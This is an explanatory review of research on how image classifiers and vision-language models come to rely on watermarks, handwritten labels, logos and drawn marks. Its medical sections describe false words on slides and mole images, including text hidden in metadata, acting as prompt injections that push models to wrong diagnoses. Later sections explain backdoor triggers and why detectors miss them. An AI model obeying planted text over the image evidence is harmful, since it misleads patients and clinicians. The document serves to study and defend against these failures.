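| ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 28 → 25 | 3 → 22 |
| ResNet-50, hardened | 57.5% → 50.4% | 22 → 21 | 14 → 27 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 28 → 28 | 3 → 13 |

The hardened version had extra training to resist small, deliberate changes to the pixels. Each cell shows the figure without the watermark first, then the figure with it.

ResNet-50's precision for Granny Smiths fell from 90.3% to 53.2% because of only 19 additional false positives. If the other classes had about as many test pictures, for a total of roughly 30,000, the fall in overall accuracy represents about 4,100 additional errors. Fewer than one in 200 of those errors was a picture misclassified as a Granny Smith. Boreiko and colleagues attribute the overall loss to the watermark's lines, which resemble features of classes such as "bow", "safety pin" and "reel". The watermark can therefore cause errors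 in classes whose training pictures had no unusual number of watermarks.

The watermark did not help any of the three classifiers recognise Granny Smiths, whereas the Chinese watermark nearly doubled the number of cartons that ResNet-50 recognised. The difference is understandable, because the classifiers already recognised most of the apples, and 93% of the training images of the apples had no watermark.

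The EfficientNet was also trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million pictures. Boreiko and colleagues take the classifier's errors as a sign that JFT-300M contains the same bias. But the classifier was also trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures, including the 90 apple pictures, and those may have been enough to cause the errors.

### What a pretrained network passes on

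Many developers don't train a network from the beginning. They take one that has already learned from a large collection, a pretrained network, and adapt it to their own task. In the simplest version, they leave the pretrained network unchanged and use it to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called features. Then they train only a new last layer, which computes the score of class k as

s_k = w_k1 h_1 + w_k2 h_2 + … + w_kn h_n,

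where the h's are the features of the picture and the w's are the new weights. If a watermark raises feature h_1 by an amount Δ, the score of every new class k changes by w_k1 × Δ.

This can happen even if the developers' own pictures have no watermarks. For example, if a feature responds to both bamboo and Chinese characters, a developer who trains a classifier for garden plants will get a large weight from that feature to "bamboo". The developer cannot tell from the training pictures that Chinese characters also raise the bamboo score. The fault appears only when someone submits a watermarked picture.

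Bykov and colleagues took DenseNet-161, pretrained on ImageNet, kept its features fixed, and trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, a collection of pictures in 256 classes. Some of the new outputs were also sensitive to Chinese characters. Leaving out the 0.5% of features that responded most strongly to the characters reduced this sensitivity considerably, which is good evidence that it came through those features.

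Pretraining can also protect a classifier, as it may have done with the PASCAL horses, because a network that already has good features for horses has less need of a source tag to recognize them. Whether pretraining helps or harms depends on which marks appear in the pretraining images and which appear in the images used for later training.

The four SWAG models that Li and colleagues tested in two versions show both effects. One version had only a new last layer trained on ImageNet, while in the other the whole network was trained further on it:

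| SWAG model | IN-W Gap, last layer only | IN-W Gap, whole network | Carton Gap, last layer only | Carton Gap, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-32gf | −6.5 | −4.5 | +22 | +30 |
| ViT-B/16 | −7.7 | −5.4 | +18 | +24 |
| ViT-L | −5.7 | −3.2 | +6 | +20 |
| ViT-H/14 | −4.9 | −3.1 | +8 | +18 |

Training the whole network on ImageNet improved all four models' overall accuracy on watermarked pictures relative to clean ones, and it also strengthened the link between the watermark and cartons. The differences in the Carton Gap are only three to seven pictures per model, but they are in the same direction for all four. ImageNet's own watermarked cartons probably explain the stronger link.

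### Networks that learn without labels

Most of these tests used older classifiers. Developers increasingly start from networks that learned from pictures without class labels, which might seem to remove the problem because a mark has no label to correlate with. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined three such networks in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same picture, such as two crops. CLIP does the same for a picture and its caption.

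The researchers trained a last layer on each network to distinguish eight kinds of truck in ImageNet. They then tested the classifiers on the original pictures and on copies with a logo added to every picture:

| Network | Original pictures | With a logo |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 400 trucks, on which CLIP made 18 more errors with the logo than without it, SimCLR made one more and Barlow Twins made no more. The researchers also computed which parts of two pictures made their features similar. For two garbage trucks with lettering in the lower left corner, CLIP relied on the lettering, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck.

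Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' training tasks. Writing in a picture often helps to identify its caption, so CLIP's training encouraged features for text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins were trained to match two crops of the same picture, which encourages features for whatever appears in both crops, and that is more often something in the centre than a logo in the corner. These two networks still used other shortcuts, and their accuracy fell by 3.6 and 7.5 points when the presence of people no longer helped to distinguish kinds of fish.

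The network trained with labels lost only 0.6 points here, although it had the same ResNet-50 design as the network that lost 26.7 points on ImageNet-W. The tests differ in several ways. The logo in this test covers less of the image than ImageNet-W's line of text across the middle, and a classifier choosing among eight kinds of truck cannot answer "carton". On ImageNet-W, CLIP models did much better than ResNet-50, although they were also larger. A network that tolerates one watermark may still respond strongly to another, so no single test can show that it is insensitive to watermarks in general.

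Learning features without labels doesn't guarantee that a classifier will ignore watermarks either. In the ImageNet-W test, a ResNet-50 that learned its features with MoCo v3, another method that matches altered versions of a picture, lost 20.7 points of accuracy and gained 44 on cartons. Its last layer was trained on ImageNet's labels, so it could still connect the watermark with cartons as long as the features encoded writing.

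Kauffmann and colleagues found a medical case of inheritance with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. They used its features to train a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays from the two sources used in the letter-swapping experiment. The classifier was 88.6% accurate on a balanced test set and wrongly flagged 10 of the 70 X-rays without COVID-19. All 10 were among the 25 X-rays without COVID-19 that came from the collection of journal figures and websites, a false positive rate of 40%. PubMedCLIP's features made pairs of COVID-19 X-rays similar because both had writing on them. That probably contributed to the false positives, but the new training data also encouraged the classifier to tell the sources apart, since most of the negative X-rays in it came from the NIH.

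BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where the team works, warned that a flaw in one network can spread to every specialised model built on it. Each developer would have to discover the flaw separately, while working on a task that the network's makers may never have considered.

Researchers still use ImageNet-W to study networks of this kind. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) includes an adapted version in a set of tests for CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. The tests compare methods for erasing a single concept from a network's features before a small classifier uses them.

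## How do models that read both images and text respond to writing on an image?

The watermark that pushed ResNet-50 towards "carton" was the Chinese word for "shortcut". ResNet-50 cannot read, so it responded only to how the characters looked. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, and most of these models can read. The meaning of the word "benign" written beside a mole can change such a model's answer, even if no training image showed that word beside a mole.

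In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model processes them together with the user's question. Many of these encoders come from CLIP or were trained the same way, so they tend to share its sensitivity to writing. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) traces that sensitivity to training captions that repeat the words in the picture.

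### False labels on pathology slides

Pathologists often write on glass slides. *A pen mark is all you need*, by Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues (preprint December 2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), tested how such notes affect general-purpose models. The study used the versions of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o available in October and November 2024. None of these models had special training in pathology, and EKFZ for Digital Health's *Potential weakness of popular AI models* suggests that models with such training would probably make fewer errors caused by notes on slides.

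Three tasks used labels in computer-generated handwriting. On slides from 14 patients with bowel cancer, the models had to give the tumour's stage, which depends on how deeply it has grown. On 13 samples from patients with breast cancer, they had to count the lymph nodes and say how many contained tumour. On 15 slides of thyroid cancer, they had to decide whether the tumour had a mutation in the BRAF gene, in a RAS gene, or in neither. The researchers made three versions of each slide: one without a label, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. They placed the label on the emptiest part of the slide. Wrong stages and node counts were at least two steps away from the truth.

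A fourth task used logos instead of answers. The researchers invented a "National Ovarian Cancer Center" and a "National Prostate Cancer Center" and put one of the two logos in the corner of 15 ovarian and 15 prostate cancer slides. The models had to choose between breast, prostate, ovarian, bowel and lung cancer.

That makes 72 cases. With three versions of each, three models and three repetitions, there were 1,944 answers, and the researchers repeated everything with an additional instruction, for a total of 3,888. Without that instruction, the accuracies were:

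| Task and mark | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour stage, no label | 38% | 50% | 68% |
| Lymph nodes, no label | 31% | 36% | 23% |
| Mutation, no label | 60% | 93% | 38% |
| These three tasks, true label | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| These three tasks, false label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Type of cancer, no logo | 30% | 43% | 18% |
| Type of cancer, matching logo | 90% | 90% | 100% |
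| Type of cancer, misleading logo | 9% | 7% | 0% |

Some of the scores on images without a mark are weaker than they look. Nine of the 15 thyroid slides had a BRAF mutation, so a model that always answered "BRAF" would also get 60%. GPT-4o's 18% on the type of cancer is no better than a random choice among five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 93% is therefore the most informative score, because the model could evidently recognise the mutation from the tissue but still answered incorrectly every time the label was wrong.

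The additional instruction was to look only at the tissue, because labels and watermarks could be misleading. With misleading marks, accuracy over all four tasks rose from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed at 0% for GPT-4o. Neither increase was statistically significant. With true marks, GPT-4o's accuracy rose significantly, from 91% to 100%, but one would expect it to fall if the model had stopped using the marks.

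Clusmann and colleagues also asked the models to flag anything suspicious or contradictory. In the mutation task, the three models together raised significantly more flags on slides with false labels than on unlabelled slides (p = 0.015). Flags did not clearly increase for tumour stage or lymph nodes, even though every false label contradicted the tissue, so a pathologist could not have relied on the models for a warning.

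Security researchers call text in a model's input a "prompt injection" when it changes what the model does, and an attacker has usually put it there. Clusmann and colleagues call pen marks incidental prompt injections because a pathologist can cause the same effect during ordinary work.

### One false word beside a mole

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have done no better on a similar test. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The researchers took 52 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive, half of melanomas and half of benign moles, and put one small word in a corner. It was "benign" on every melanoma and "malign" on every mole. They submitted each image three times to each model through its public website, which gave 156 answers per model for each version of the images:

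| Model | Correct without the word | Correct with the false word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 1.9% |

The models were wrong on nearly every image, which suggests that they followed the word in the corner. Distraction cannot explain these results, because a model that lost all information about the lesion would still be right about half the time. The study had no neutral word for comparison, and it does not show how much a true word would have helped.

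Asking the models again would not have revealed the error. On the clean images, each model changed its answer across the three rounds for 15 to 25% of the lesions. With the false word on the image, the models repeated the same wrong answer for 98 to 100% of the lesions. Their stated confidence did not fall on average, and GPT-5.4's rose by 6.3 points on a 100-point scale. Accuracy on other questions, such as the patient's age and the part of the body, hardly changed (45.9% without the word, 44.3% with it), so the rest of the answer looked as plausible as before.

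The false word was just as effective when the researchers put it in the file's metadata and left the picture unchanged. So erasing visible writing would not be enough to protect these systems, though the experiment does not show which part of each service passed the metadata to the model.

This test was a deliberate worst case, in which whoever adds the word knows the diagnosis and writes the opposite. In practice, a word left on a screenshot from a teaching file would often be correct. The result shows how much a word can change the answer, but doesn't measure how often that happens to patients.

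### A shortcut, or a reasonable use of context?

Clusmann and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to Clever Hans and suspect that the models exploit correlations in their training data. But they acknowledge that a handwritten label probably records an earlier diagnosis and is more often right than wrong. A doctor who received a slide with "BRAF" written on it would also take the note seriously.

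How seriously depends on how reliable the note is compared with one's own reading. Suppose that a model chooses between two mutations and is right 93% of the time from the tissue alone, that pathologists' notes are right 99% of the time, and that the two kinds of error are independent. When note and tissue reading disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds in favour of the note are

(0.99 × 0.07) / (0.01 × 0.93) ≈ 7.5.

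The model should then follow the note every time, and it would score 0% on a test of only false notes. If notes were right only 90% of the time, the odds would be about 0.7 and the model should follow the tissue. In the experiment, half of the labels were false, but each query was separate, so the models could not find that out. The 0% alone therefore does not prove that they weigh evidence badly.

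The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the moles. A model that is right about 60% of the time should rely on any word on the image that is right more often than that, over its own judgment. General-purpose models still get surprisingly little from medical pictures. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that seeing the exam's images did not significantly help GPT-5.1 and helped the Claude models of late 2025 only modestly. Gemini 3 Pro benefited more.

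The hospital logo is a stronger test because it states no diagnosis from someone who had examined the tissue. The logos were also new, so no model could have learned from training pictures that this emblem goes with ovarian cancer. The link must have come from the words in it. That makes the logo an odd kind of shortcut feature, since the definition requires a spurious correlation in the training data. The logo is still relevant, because a centre for ovarian cancer presumably handles mostly ovarian tissue, and someone who couldn't interpret the slide would sensibly guess "ovarian". GPT-4o was in that position, since it performed at chance level without a logo. Claude 3 Opus was not entirely in that position, because it had recognised prostate cancer in 58% of its answers on those slides.

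The models did not set aside the notes on the images even when told to look only at the tissue and warned that marks could mislead. This is harder to reconcile with sensible use of context. Even if the notes in a hospital's archive are excellent, a user who wants an independent second opinion needs the model to ignore them.

There is some evidence that models give less weight to writing when the picture itself is clear. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed everyday objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They made a second copy of each of the 1,162 photographs in which they painted over the word in the colour of the note, so that both copies showed a note. Each model then had to choose between the object and the word:

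| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 99.3% | 91.1% |

CLIP chose the written word for about two thirds of the pictures. Both LLaVA models use this version of CLIP as their image encoder, so the larger one's better result probably comes from its language model. But a larger model does not always do better, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, reached only 71.0%.

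GPT-4o lost fewer than three points of accuracy on the sticky-note images, whereas an earlier version lost all its accuracy on the slides. One explanation is that a clock is easier to recognise than a tumour stage. Another is that "taxi" on a sticky note doesn't describe the clock, while a stage written on a slide is obviously about the tumour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall from 93% to 0% favours the second explanation, since the model could read those slides well without help, but that result comes from only 15 slides.

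Better experiments could show whether a model uses notes as context or as a learned shortcut. If it uses them as context, it should rely on them less when told that a careless student wrote them or that they belong to another patient. It should also follow a false note less often on slides that are easy for it to classify. A learned shortcut would produce much the same errors in all these cases. Researchers could also vary meaning and appearance independently by writing the same diagnosis in different inks and languages, and meaningless words in the same ink. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) included a control of this kind for image encoders and found that neutral text of matching size and contrast on skin photographs did not shift the encoder's features the way diagnostic words did.

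That result supports an effect of meaning, but relying on meaning can also be a bad habit. A model may have learned from millions of captioned pictures that text is usually the best guide to the answer, and apply this where it does not hold. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found that text dominated the decisions of medical models even when the image contained usable evidence, and that irrelevant clinical history also influenced them. This suggests a general over-reliance on text, including writing on images, more than a learned link between one kind of mark and one diagnosis. Retraining a model on pictures whose labels are no more accurate than chance would test this directly, but only the companies that own commercial models can retrain them this way.

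### Red circles and other marks without words

Models that can read still have associations with the look of a mark. The clearest example comes from *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2023), which found that drawing a plain red circle around part of a picture makes CLIP respond mainly to that part. In one test, the researchers used CLIP to match a list of body parts to a list of positions in a photograph of a bird. They circled each position in turn, measured how well the picture matched phrases such as "an image of the right ear", adapted to the animal, and computed the best overall pairing of names and positions. With circles, 58.2% of the names went to the correct position, compared with 25.5% when the picture was cropped around each position and 8.2% with random pairing. Unlike a crop, a circle keeps the rest of the bird in view, which helps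 to tell one part from another.

Circles worked better than arrows, squares or crosses. Red was the best colour, but only slightly better than green (an average of 36.4% against 34.3% across different sizes, before the pairing step). Shtedritski and colleagues attribute the effect to people's habit of circling things in red. They searched for examples in six million pictures from a collection that forms part of CLIP's training data. A program picked out the 10,000 most likely candidates, and among these they found 70 with drawn marks, or about 0.001% of the six million, though the program may have missed some. At the same rate, CLIP's 400 million training pictures would still include about 4,700 with marks. Only the larger models learned to use the marks well, and the smallest CLIP model scored 19.1% on the test with birds.

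A red circle can also make CLIP models more likely to match a picture of a person to a criminal description. Shtedritski and colleagues had five CLIP models sort pictures of people into positive descriptions such as "honest person", neutral ones such as "person", and criminal ones such as "thief". On 1,352 cropped photographs of people, the circle raised the share matched to criminal descriptions for all five models, by between 3.9 and 32.1 percentage points. On 1,000 computer-generated faces, it raised the share for four models by 9.6 to 17.0 points and lowered it for one by 5.2 points. The researchers suspect that the training data included news pictures and police footage in which someone had circled a suspect or a missing person.

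Unlike the word "benign", a circle doesn't describe the person inside it, so its effect looks much more like an ordinary shortcut. The details are uncertain, because the researchers did not repeat this test with other colours or shapes. The models also classified faces poorly before anyone drew a circle. The one with the best score on birds put 63.9% of the unmarked artificial faces in the criminal group.

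Later models remain sensitive to the design of such marks. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. When they changed only the markers, accuracy varied by up to 21%, and no marker was best for every model. Llama 4 Scout did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers but worse with blue ones. On average, though, marker size and label position mattered more than marker colour.

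Colour can also alter how a model interprets words. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested four open models from 2024 on pictures of short sentences that mixed praise and criticism. They asked whether each sentence was positive (scored 1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). For Qwen2-VL-7B, printing the positive words in green or blue raised the average score by up to 0.42, and printing the negative words in red lowered it by up to 0.48. The colours hardly changed the scores of two versions of LLaVA. In longer texts with all the praise in one half and all the criticism in the other, Qwen2-VL-7B's answer always matched the sentiment of the second half, regardless of colour.

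## What happens when marks are added to trace, protect or sabotage data?

A doctor who inks a mole and a seller who watermarks a photograph of a carton don't intend to influence a classifier. Other people mark images because they expect software to process them. Companies mark AI-generated videos so that viewers can trace them, owners of photographs try to make them useless for training, and attackers plant marks that let them control a classifier later. A network learns these marks for the same reason that it learns ink, which is that they predict the label in the training data. The main differences are in purpose, frequency and consistency:

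| Mark | Purpose | Training images with the mark | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical ink | To guide a doctor | 2.5% in ISIC 2019 | Similar colours, varying outlines |
| Watermark on AI-generated video | To show the source | Most generated videos, no real ones | One design per generator |
| Protective watermark | To spoil training | Every image | One number or pattern per class |
| Backdoor trigger | To control the classifier's answers | Often about 1%, sometimes far more | Usually identical |

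### Watermarks on AI-generated video

Some video generators put a visible watermark on everything they produce. Programs that detect AI-generated video should work with or without the watermark, but they are often trained on watermarked generated videos and unmarked real ones. In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) tested how much ten detectors depend on the watermark. They collected 3,000 real videos and 3,500 from five generators, including OpenAI's Sora 2, and left the generators' watermarks in the training set.

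All ten detectors recognised fewer of the generated test videos after software removed the watermarks, with drops of 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. When the researchers added a Sora 2 watermark to real videos, nine of the ten detectors correctly accepted fewer of them as real, and the changes across all ten ranged from −9.0 to +1.6 points. The most accurate detector recognised 78.4% of the generated videos before the watermarks were removed and 69.3% afterwards. Its false alarm rate on real videos rose from 13.6% to 22.2% when the watermark was added.

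Removing a watermark means repainting part of the picture, which could itself lower a detector's score. As a control, the researchers repainted an equally large area elsewhere and left the watermark in place. This lowered the scores of six of the detectors by only 1.4 to 2.0 points, whereas removing the watermark had lowered them by 5.5 to 9.1.

D3, a detector that analyses motion between frames, lost 6.6 points on the generated videos and 7.5 on the real ones. This is hard to explain as a learned shortcut, because D3 needs no training. The watermark presumably disturbs its measurements directly, which could also explain part of the other detectors' losses. Retraining gives better evidence of a learned shortcut, since two detectors regained 3.4 to 3.8 points when their training data also included generated videos without watermarks and real videos with fake watermarks.

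The losses were largest for Sora 2, at 11.1 to 13.8 points across four detectors, compared with 2.6 to 6.2 points for the generators Pika and Open-Sora 2. *RobustSora* attributes this to Sora 2's more prominent watermark. But Sora 2's videos were also the most realistic, so a detector would have less other evidence to use without the watermark.

*The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) showed the causal effect more cleanly, using audio. Two detectors were trained identically, except that all the fake speech in one detector's training data had an inaudible watermark. That detector's error rate was 0.7% when the fakes in the test had the watermark and 31.2% when they did not. It also flagged 58% of real recordings as fake once they had the watermark, compared with 0.3% for the other detector.

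### Watermarks meant to spoil training

A photographer who publishes pictures online cannot easily stop others from training on them. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (Evtimov, Covert and colleagues, 2021) proposed making the pictures less useful for training by giving each class its own shortcut. In one version, the researchers numbered the classes and wrote each picture's class number on it in half-transparent handwritten digits. A network can then fit the training labels by reading the digits, which leaves it with little basis for classifying ordinary photographs.

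With these watermarks, the best accuracy on unmarked pictures fell from above 70% to below 40% on CIFAR-10, and from above 50% to below 30% on ImageNet. A sparse pattern of bright pixels lowered accuracy about as much. Chance is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks may still have learned quite a lot about the objects.

A network can also learn a mark that varies in outline. The researchers picked a different handwritten digit for each picture, so two airplanes could have zeros of different shapes. Every class had a watermark, so the network had to distinguish the digits and could not rely on the presence of a watermark alone. Ink stains also vary in outline, but two stains have less in common than two handwritten zeros do.

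Later researchers have mostly used changes too faint to see, and call the protected pictures "unlearnable examples". *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) tested what networks learn from them by adding the pattern of one class to test pictures of another. The pattern determined the prediction, as expected of a shortcut.

The protection often fails against someone who expects it. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eleven protected versions of CIFAR-10, then retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean pictures. A network with random features reached 36.0% accuracy after the same retraining. Networks trained on six of the protected versions beat that by more than ten points, and the best reached 70.0%. A network trained on another version reached 34.1%, so some methods did keep useful features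 out of the network.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also showed that software can estimate and remove a pattern shared by every picture in a class. They add that the methods usually require changes to more than half of the training set, which a single photographer rarely controls, and that nobody can update a published picture when a new countermeasure appears.

Pretraining also makes data harder to protect. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) notes that people who train on data without permission typically start from a pretrained network. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six protection methods in this situation. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after further training on clean pictures. When the pictures were protected, it still reached between 54% and 83% with five of the methods, and 23% with the sixth. Pretraining may have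 protected the PASCAL horse classifier from the source tag in the same way.

The same researchers designed a method against pretrained networks that reduced accuracy to 14.4%, but it is too new to show whether the protection will last. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that, with another new method, a network still reached 74.5% accuracy when its training included a standard defence against small pixel changes. The paper calls such a network largely unusable because its accuracy is 21.5% below the result on the original pictures. This protection would probably not satisfy an owner who wanted the pictures to teach a network nothing.

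### Stickers on stop signs

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker plants in training data so that a model gives an output the attacker chose whenever the pattern appears. *BadNets* (2017) describes an early example with American traffic signs. The researchers added a picture of a small sticker to some stop signs in the training data and labelled those signs as speed-limit signs. They used three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower) and trained a separate network for each.

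The networks classified 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an untampered network, so testing on ordinary signs would have done little to reveal the tampering. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, a tampered network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

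The trigger still had some effect after the researchers retrained a tampered network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network retrained from an untampered one was 72.7% and 70.2% accurate, respectively. A developer who starts from a pretrained network can therefore inherit its sensitivity to a planted mark, just as with an accidental watermark.

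False labels distinguish a trigger from an accidental mark, but an attacker doesn't always need them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) added computer-generated hats to ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the network's predictions towards "cat". Apart from the intent, this is the same as a collection in which most of the inked lesions are melanomas.

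### Ordinary objects as triggers

A trigger can also be an object in the scene. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), researchers tested seven everyday objects as triggers for face recognition by photographing volunteers with each one. Taking such photographs is slow, so for *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched two large public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that already appear alongside many others. The objects they found included jeans, chain-link fences, doormats, wheels and chairs.

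They then selected pictures from these collections for new training sets, mostly with ten classes. About a fifth of the training pictures showed the trigger object and had a false label. Networks trained on the Open Images sets assigned 68% of test pictures with the trigger object to the chosen class. Their accuracy on other pictures was 72%, compared with 79% for networks without a backdoor. The collections supply suitable pictures, but someone still has to change the labels, so the experiment does not show that jeans already mislead networks trained on the original labels.

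Some objects can trigger a particular label without any tampering with the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". This label is hardly wrong, since the picture now contains one, but it shows that a small addition can override everything else in the scene.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, used a computer to search 56 models for input changes that would consistently produce a wrong answer. The models had no known tampering, and some were for text or program code. The search found 315 such changes. One was a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, which made an ImageNet network assign 93.8% of the validation pictures to a single class.

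The researchers name the dataset as the main cause. Patterns they computed from three networks also worked on other networks trained on the same data, mostly with success rates above 70%. This suggests the networks had learned some of the same features from the data, but it does not show which training pictures were responsible. An optimisation program produced the patterns, and a person would be unlikely to draw most of them by chance.

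### Recognising a marked training image

A rare mark can also reveal which pictures a developer used to train a model. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's outputs to guess whether a particular picture was in its training set. If the set contains only pictures of patients with a certain disease, a correct guess could reveal a patient's diagnosis. When Yang and colleagues tried such an attack on their networks, it was generally more accurate for the marked pictures than for pictures overall, mainly when few training pictures had the mark.

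An experiment by Leino and Fredrikson (2020) illustrates the risk that a classifier will reveal information about its training images. The training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the trained classifier gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background. Someone could therefore infer that the photograph existed by testing pictures of other people against pink.

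The same weakness can help an owner trace the use of their pictures. Sablayrolles and others (2020), cited by Yang and colleagues, designed marks that show whether a model has trained on the pictures that carry them. A developer could use differential privacy to prevent a network from learning rare marks. This training method adds noise to limit the influence of any one person's data. The limit is mathematically guaranteed, but the method can greatly reduce accuracy.

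### Can backdoor defences find accidental marks?

Security researchers have written many programs to find planted triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no such program can work without assumptions, because a trigger is just another feature that predicts a label. Accidental marks, such as ink and source tags, violate many of the usual assumptions, so these programs may miss them.

According to *UNICORN* (2023), most programs that reconstruct triggers build on Neural Cleanse, which searches for a fixed pattern of pixels and so assumes that the trigger always looks the same. A source tag in a constant corner fits this assumption fairly well, but ink stains with different outlines do not. *UNICORN* presents a broader search, and the triggers it reconstructed had an average success rate of 95.6%, but researchers had planted the original triggers.

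Other defences look for training pictures that the network represents differently from the rest of their class. A stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign may well stand out in this way, but an inked melanoma labelled "melanoma" probably resembles its class. The inked picture also violates a third assumption, that tampered pictures don't improve accuracy on clean ones, because the lesion under or beside the ink is a real melanoma.

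Wenger and colleagues tried four defences on their networks with everyday triggers. Neural Cleanse identified the attacker's chosen class in 16% of the networks. Two other defences found 4.0% and 9.7% of the mislabelled pictures. The fourth found 65%, but deleting the pictures it flagged and retraining lowered the trigger's success by only 4% on average. That small drop is less surprising given that a network can learn a mark from very few examples. Accidental marks could be even harder to detect, since the pictures that contain them are labelled correctly.

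Tao and colleagues compared three older scanners with their own program on normally trained models. The scanners found 24, 53 and 65 of the weaknesses, and the program found 315. The comparison favours their program because it searched for more kinds of change, but it shows that the older scanners found only patches. Such scanners also sometimes report a backdoor in a model that nobody has tampered with. A security team would count this as a false alarm, but it might help a developer find shortcuts.

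Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is the average model output on pictures with the feature, such as the margin by which the labelled class wins, after training on k other pictures with it. A feature is strong if one more example changes the output a lot. Their program flags the pictures that share the strongest feature, and it worked well on a variety of standard planted triggers.

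A rare accidental mark could be strong in this sense, because the first few examples can have a large effect. A mark on thousands of pictures might not be, if the network has already learned it and another example changes little. Harmless features can be strong too. In an example from Khaddaj and colleagues, each new picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Someone would have to look at the flagged pictures to find out whether they share a watermark or a dog breed.

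## How can one show that a trained model relies on a mark?

Finding a watermark in the training images does not show that the model relies on it. The most direct check is to change only the mark and see whether the model's output changes.

### Testing a suspected mark

A paired-image test compares a model's outputs on the same image with and without a mark. For example, to test whether a melanoma classifier relies on surgical ink, a developer can use an editing program to add ink to copies of ink-free photographs, then run both versions through the classifier. Both versions need the same cropping, resizing and file compression, so it is safest to open and save the clean version in the editing program too.

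The developer should count the changed decisions separately for each class, because opposite changes can cancel out in overall accuracy. Suppose that without ink the classifier correctly labels all 100 benign moles and 80 of 100 melanomas. With ink, it wrongly flags 30 of the moles but also catches 15 of the 20 melanomas it had missed. Overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 82.5%, because the 15 new correct decisions offset half of the 30 new errors.

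The classifier may have changed its decision on those 30 moles because the ink hid some skin and added an edge, as any stain would, rather than because it responds to ink itself. To test this, the developer makes a third version of each photograph, with a neutral patch of the same size in the same place. If the patch changes the classifier's decision to "malignant" for 8 of the 100 moles, covering the image does not explain the other 22 changes.

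Because every mole appears in all three versions, one can also test whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose the model's prediction changes with both the ink and the patch for 6 moles, only with the ink for 24, and only with the patch for 2. If ink and patch were equally disruptive, the 26 moles whose prediction changed with just one of them would split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 2 would then occur about once in 100,000 such tests.

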